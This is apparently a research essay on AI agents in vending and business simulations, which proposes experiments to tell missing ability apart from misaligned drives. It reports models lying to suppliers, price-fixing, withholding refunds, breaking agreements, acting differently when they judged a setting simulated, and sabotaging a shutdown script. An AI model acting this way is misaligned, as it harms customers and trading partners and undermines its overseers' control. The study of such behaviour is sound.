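The Arena prompt, as quoted by Distill Intelligence, adds to the pressure by warning that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others will be shut down. Omohundro's argument implies that an agent would try to avoid a shutdown. But the prompt makes profit the only way to avoid it, so the Arena results cannot distinguish self-protection from ordinary pursuit of the goal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a milder prompt, used for a real shop in the company's office, that told the model to generate profits by stocking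 popular products.

People disagree about how far the prompt excuses the models. A well-behaved model can play Diplomacy, a board game in which players routinely deceive one another, and a simulated market might count as a similar game. But Anthropic intends Claude to follow its own ethical standards, and a prompt that doesn't ask for honesty is a fair way to test whether it does.

Anthropic's accounts of misbehaviour outside the vending test also describe excessive zeal for the task. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which the company wrote that incidents with Mythos Preview generally involved reckless measures to complete a difficult task set by a user. Anthropic reports misbehaviour by the later Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says these actions served the user's task and not "any independent goal". Anthropic is judging its own products,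 but its accounts agree with what Andon Labs saw.

### Collusion that did not pay

Claude Fable 5 is the hardest case for this explanation, because it misbehaved and still did badly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, and it finished behind both. In another set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to collude.

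In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It kept colluding after stating a reason not to, much as Opus 4.8 kept its cash after stating a reason to spend it.

Finishing last does not show that the model kept colluding at the expense of its score, because it might have earned even less without the cartels. The reasons it wrote down also refer to margins and payoffs, which are the assigned goal. To count as a drive, the collusion would have to continue in a setting where colluding visibly loses money.

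The model still would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect, regardless of how harmful they are, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. Opus 4.8 gave similar reasons when it turned down a cartel, writing that collusion was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity when it declined.

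Both newer models often wrote that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs itself said models behave differently in simulation and proposed addressing this with more realistic tests and real businesses. The vending results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would treat real customers.

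### Good scores with bad conduct, and the reverse

The vending score includes money earned by lying but does not record the lie. For Andon Labs' real vending machines, *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers capabilities and misbehaviour as separate categories. The simulated results show why this separation is necessary.

| Model | Result in the vending test | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Record score when released | False claims to suppliers, an unpaid refund, a cartel |
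| Claude Opus 4.7 | Best solo score as of June 2026 | Deceptive and power-seeking practices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing, less often than its predecessors |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7, and last of three in the Arena | Started every cartel in its Arena runs, lied to a supplier |
| GPT-5.5 | Ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena | Never accepted an offer to collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | Record solo score in July 2026 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements, ignored complaints |

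Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with honest tactics. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, but it is consistent with the results Andon Labs published later. Evidently, a model could do well against these rivals without misconduct.

Most of the losses behind Opus 4.8's lower score had causes other than honesty. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it kept its own prices above its competitors' after sales had stopped. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars in a year by avoiding refunds, far less than the $9,000 that Opus 4.8 lost on one membership. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than its predecessor in several agentic settings, for example when resisting malicious instructions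 hidden in the text it reads.

Part of the problem was how Opus 4.8 used its memory. At the highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the harness had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result. At a lower setting, it did much better but still worse than Opus 4.7. On this evidence, the model's poor allocation was mostly a capability gap that happened to coincide with better conduct.

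The Vending Times account of Claude Opus 5 needs correcting. The model's average of $11,182 came from solo runs, as TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, explains. In the Arena round against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, it came second with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the model's invented bids, its broken agreements with rivals, and customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports "no new concerning alignment properties". The two findings are compatible if the conduct was not new, and earlier Claude models had done much the same in the vending test.

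## Tests that tell the explanations apart

The final bank balance could not show why Claude Opus 4.8 did badly in the vending test, because a model that avoided spending could have ended with just as little money. A low score could come from a missing ability, a misaligned drive, or a fault in the harness or the stated goal.

Suppose three agents pass every month in EnterpriseArena and go bankrupt in month 50. The first never works out that new funding can take six months to arrive. The second works this out but avoids selling shares no matter the consequences. The third decides to raise money the following month, but the harness wipes the conversation before the agent has saved a note. All three score zero and have identical lists of actions. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the task and see whether the behaviour changes.

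Measuring conduct separately from success also helps. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on command-line tasks and planted extra instructions where the agents would find them. Some helped with the task, and others were distractors that the user had not asked for. How well agents completed the tasks was only weakly related to how well they kept to what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent but did comparatively poorly on the second measure. Agents usually did the extra work alongside the user's task, so a success score alone would have missed the problem.

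The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven changes to an allocation task.

| Change | The models lack an ability | The models pursue something else | The harness or stated goal is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the plan | Large improvement if planning was the problem, little if execution was | The agent leaves the plan where it conflicts with the drive | Improvement only if the plan replaces something the harness or prompt left out |
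| Reveal hidden information | Improvement if the agent was estimating badly | The behaviour continues | Improvement if the harness made the information hard to get |
| Make accumulation costly | It stops once the agent understands the cost | It continues | It stops if the prompt states the cost clearly |
| Rename money as a neutral token | Little change, or worse results as business knowledge stops helping | It continues if the token still does what money did | It stops if the original wording caused it |
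| Ask for the policy before the action | A poor policy, or a good one applied badly | A good policy, then departures in one direction | A good policy for a different goal |
| Change the harness or prompt | Little change | Little change | Large improvement |
| Train briefly on the task | Improvement that carries over to similar tasks | Quick change in training, with the old behaviour returning elsewhere | The agent learns what the score rewards |

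### Supplying the plan or the missing facts

Lu and colleagues' map of EnterpriseArena is the best test so far of whether giving an agent a plan helps. The agent usually survived when it had this optional advice, which is evidence against a strong drive to avoid raising money, at least in that one model. But the map also included a reminder to look up notes, so the result doesn't show whether the agent lacked an ability or the harness made memory hard to use. Giving some agents only the plan and others only the reminder would help separate these explanations.

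A plan worded as an order also tests obedience, because an agent may follow an explicit order despite a mild drive to do otherwise. Researchers can reduce this problem by presenting the plan as what successful managers did.

A further test could show whether Claude Opus 4.8 left cash idle at the football club because it estimated player prices badly. The harness would reveal to the agent the lowest price each selling club would accept. If the agent then spent its reserves on players, it had been estimating prices badly, but if it still kept the money, poor estimates could not be the reason.

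A standard problem in inventory management shows what a supplied formula can rule out. A newsvendor must order stock for one period before knowing the demand. If each missed sale costs *u* in lost profit and each unsold unit costs *o*, the best order is large enough to cover demand with probability

u ÷ (u + o).

A seller who buys at 3 and sells at 12 loses 9 on each missed sale and 3 on each unsold unit, so the order should cover demand 75% of the time. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, the best order is 225. If the purchase price rises to 9, the best order falls to 75. People tend to order too little in the first case and too much in the second.

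*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found the same pattern in three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. GPT-4 deviated up to 70% more than people did. The errors persisted when the researchers supplied the formula, so ignorance of it was not the cause. They also persisted when every possible order made a profit, which counts against loss aversion. General caution doesn't fit either, since a cautious agent would order too little in both cases.

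The three researchers attribute the errors to the models' architecture, but they did not vary architecture on its own, and the models also differ in their training. GPT-4o came close to the best orders. An inability to apply a known formula reliably would explain the results just as well.

### Changing what money costs and what it is called

If an agent hoards cash, researchers can charge it for holding more than it needs and show it the charge every month. An agent pursuing the assigned goal should then hold less, while one with a misaligned drive to accumulate cash should keep hoarding even when it can state what this costs.

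Continuing under a penalty is not enough to show that a model has a drive, however. In BioBlue, models kept consuming as the penalties grew, but one seemed to be extending a number series. To test for this, Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes removing the history and showing the model only the current state, which is enough to work out the best action in these tasks. If the runaway behaviour stops, the model was probably copying its own past choices. If it resumes from an unbalanced state with no history to copy, copying cannot be the whole explanation. Pihlakas also suggests inserting runaway choices into the history of a model that has behaved well, to see whether it continues them. He presents these tests as plans and reports no results.

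Researchers can test for habits copied from business writing by renaming the business terms. The harness could call dollars "tokens", the company "the system" and selling shares "operation B", without changing any rules. If GPT-5.4 avoids selling shares because so much business writing warns about dilution, it should use operation B more freely. A drive to hold whatever the task rewards should persist under the new names. The agent's final score could fall because it can no longer draw on what it knows about business, so researchers should look at the specific behaviour as well.

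*AIM-Bench* (2025) contains a milder version of this test. Its agents place newsvendor orders for 20 rounds under one of two prompts, which describe the same problem in terms of either profit or cost. A difference in orders between the prompts would show that wording affects decisions, but not whether the wording of ordinary business tasks causes the errors, since both prompts describe a business.

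### Asking for the policy first

Before an agent acts, researchers can ask it what policy it intends to follow. A poor answer suggests that the agent doesn't know what to do. If the answer is good but the action doesn't match it, the agent has a knowing-doing gap.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, makes a similar distinction between awareness failure, in which the agent doesn't recognise a constraint, and compliance failure, in which it recognises the constraint but doesn't follow it. In several of its cases, a model correctly identified a constraint and then gave reasons for not following it. The two failures may need different training to correct.

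An agent may fail to follow its stated policy because it executes the policy badly or because some drive pushes it away from the policy. The direction of its departures helps to tell these apart. Suppose the policy is to keep a reserve of 20. If the agent ends up with 10 in some runs and 30 in others, it is probably executing the policy badly. If it nearly always ends up with 35, something is pushing it to keep more.

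The question can alter the result, because the agent's answer stays in the conversation and may influence later actions. Pihlakas suggests asking such questions in a separate copy of the conversation, which leaves the original run unchanged. Asking in the main run as well would show whether stating a policy makes the agent more likely to follow it.

### Changing the harness or the instructions

EnterpriseArena could easily be changed to keep a longer history and display the balance automatically. GPT-5.4's input in month 58 would then have included its remaining balance of $0.55 million. If the model had still passed that month, stale information could not have been the reason.

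A separate test should check whether the goal was stated clearly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looked like self-preservation. Schlatter and colleagues told models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down, but the models often sabotaged the shutdown script. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared.

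An equivalent change to EnterpriseArena would be to state that the score deducts nothing for debt or for selling shares. If GPT-5.4 then raised money readily, its earlier caution would have come from an assumption about what its employer wanted. In Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, stating a goal changed which models did best, so such changes matter in allocation too.

### Training briefly on the task

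Short training can show whether a failure is easy to remove. Schmied and colleagues' small models learned to explore more, and Wu and colleagues' travel agents went from almost no successes to many. But quick improvement alone doesn't distinguish the explanations, because a model can learn a missing procedure as quickly as it can lose a bad habit. Researchers should therefore also test the trained model in a different simulation, or with the money renamed, where an ability should carry over at least partly but a drive that training suppressed in only one setting may reappear.

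Narrow training can also make a model less consistent and worse at mathematics. Graham and colleagues asked ordinary and narrowly trained models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers by whether they contradicted one another. Leading models gave the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. A model trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 16 percentage points.

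Most of these models had learned from examples of bad or biased behaviour, so training on sound financial decisions might do less harm. In two of them, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original consistency. A brief training test should include ordinary data and check the model's general skills afterwards.

### Bias and variance over repeated runs

Repeating the same decision many times gives another kind of evidence. If the best decision is known, the average squared error splits into two parts:

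error = (average decision − best decision)² + variance.

The squared term is the squared bias, which measures how far the agent's average decision is from the target. The variance measures how much its decisions differ from run to run. Suppose a company should hold a reserve of $20 million.

| Agent | Average reserve | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
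| A | 35 | 225 | 4 | 229 | 1.7% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 225 | 225 | 100% |

The two agents have almost the same error but behave very differently. Agent A typically holds between 33 and 37, so it makes nearly the same mistake every time. Agent B typically holds anything from 5 to 35 and is right on average, which is hard to explain by a stable drive to hold too much or too little.

Agent A might end up with 35 because it has a drive to hoard, because it counts a bill of 15 twice in every run, or because its prompt requires an excessive reserve. A large bias therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. For example, GPT-5.4's failure to raise money in EnterpriseArena was almost entirely bias, but outdated balances and a copied habit could both have contributed to it.

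Some of the variation between full runs of EnterpriseArena comes from noise in the simulator. Restarting the agent many times from the same saved month removes that noise. With few repetitions, random error also looks like bias. If Agent B made only five decisions, their average would differ from 20 by chance, which would add an expected 45 to the measured squared bias and make a fifth of the agent's error appear systematic. With 30 decisions, that share would fall to about 3%.

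### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this division to language models on a large scale. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently, and defined

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error,

where both totals cover a whole set of questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means that its errors are all inconsistent.

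The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. For the software repairs, the target was to pass every automatic check, and the researchers recorded which ones each attempt passed. None of the tasks involved allocating a scarce resource.

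In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was much less consistent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason longer because it is already switching between answers. Raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, though a manager gets only one attempt.

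The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistency between attempts). In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

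### Criticisms of the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, argues that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment consistently missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would call them misaligned. The post also points out that the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. A reply from the paper's side conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency".

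Graham and colleagues criticise the calculation itself. For multiple-choice questions, they show that the measure for a single question is roughly

(1 − share of the most common answer) ÷ (1 − share of the correct answer).

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The first model scores so high because the measure describes only the errors, and a model that is nearly always right has no consistent error. The usual squared-error calculation gives similar scores, 0.89 and 0.11.

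The measure is more misleading when researchers use it to compare models of different sizes. Suppose a small model always gets one question wrong and answers another correctly eight times out of nine. Its error-incoherence over the two questions is about 0.1. A larger model that always answers the first question correctly and does equally well on the second has an error-incoherence of 1. The two models are equally consistent, and the measure is higher for the larger model only because that model is more accurate.

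Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models were therefore more consistent overall, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Studies of allocation should report bias and variance separately, because both can improve greatly without their ratio showing it.

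### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could test the effect of size and the three explanations together. It would run the Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all with the same reasoning settings, in a modified EnterpriseArena. Every model would face the same ten simulated economic histories, with downturns at different times, including some at the start.

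The harness would show the balance each month, keep a longer history and state the full scoring formula. The experiment would then combine two interventions:

- **Supplying the plan.** Half the conditions include a description of a successful funding policy, and half do not.
- **Making accumulation costly.** In half the conditions, the company pays a visible monthly charge on cash above a level that a scripted policy has shown to be sufficient. In the other half, cash counts in full.

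Each model size would have 200 runs with neither intervention, enough to rule out a 10-point benefit from size under the assumptions used earlier. Each would also have 50 runs in each of the other three conditions and 50 in the original harness for comparison. The total is 1,600 runs, or about 640,000 model replies if every model averages as many replies per run as Qwen3.5-9B.

Three scripts would provide baselines. One passes every month, one requests $20 million of equity every month, and one carries out the supplied plan exactly. Comparing an agent that has the plan with the third script would show how much the agent loses through poor execution. Researchers would also restart each agent 30 times from several saved months and compare its decisions with the third script's, to measure the agent's bias and variance without the effects of luck.

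If all four models went bankrupt in nearly every pilot run, the researchers should make the downturns milder before the main experiment. Otherwise a floor effect would hide any benefit from size.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Agents without the plan do much better than in the original harness and come close to the scripted plan | The harness or stated goal was at fault |
| Agents do badly without the plan and well with it, and hold less cash when holding it is costly | They lacked the ability to plan |
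| Agents with the plan still fail, with errors scattered on both sides of the script's decisions | They lack the ability to execute a plan |
| Agents with the plan depart from it in the same direction in most runs and keep accumulating despite the charge | They have a misaligned drive |

Before accepting a drive as the explanation, researchers should ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, how much the charge is costing it. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent is consistently miscalculating. If the answer is right, they should repeat the runs with the history removed to rule out self-imitation and money renamed to rule out habits from business writing.

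The effect of size would need to be measured separately in each condition, because a benefit that appeared only when models had the plan would suggest better execution rather than better judgement. Survival could also stay flat if larger models planned better but departed from the plan more often in one direction, so that the two effects cancelled out. In that case, the saved-month decisions would show bias growing with size while variance fell.
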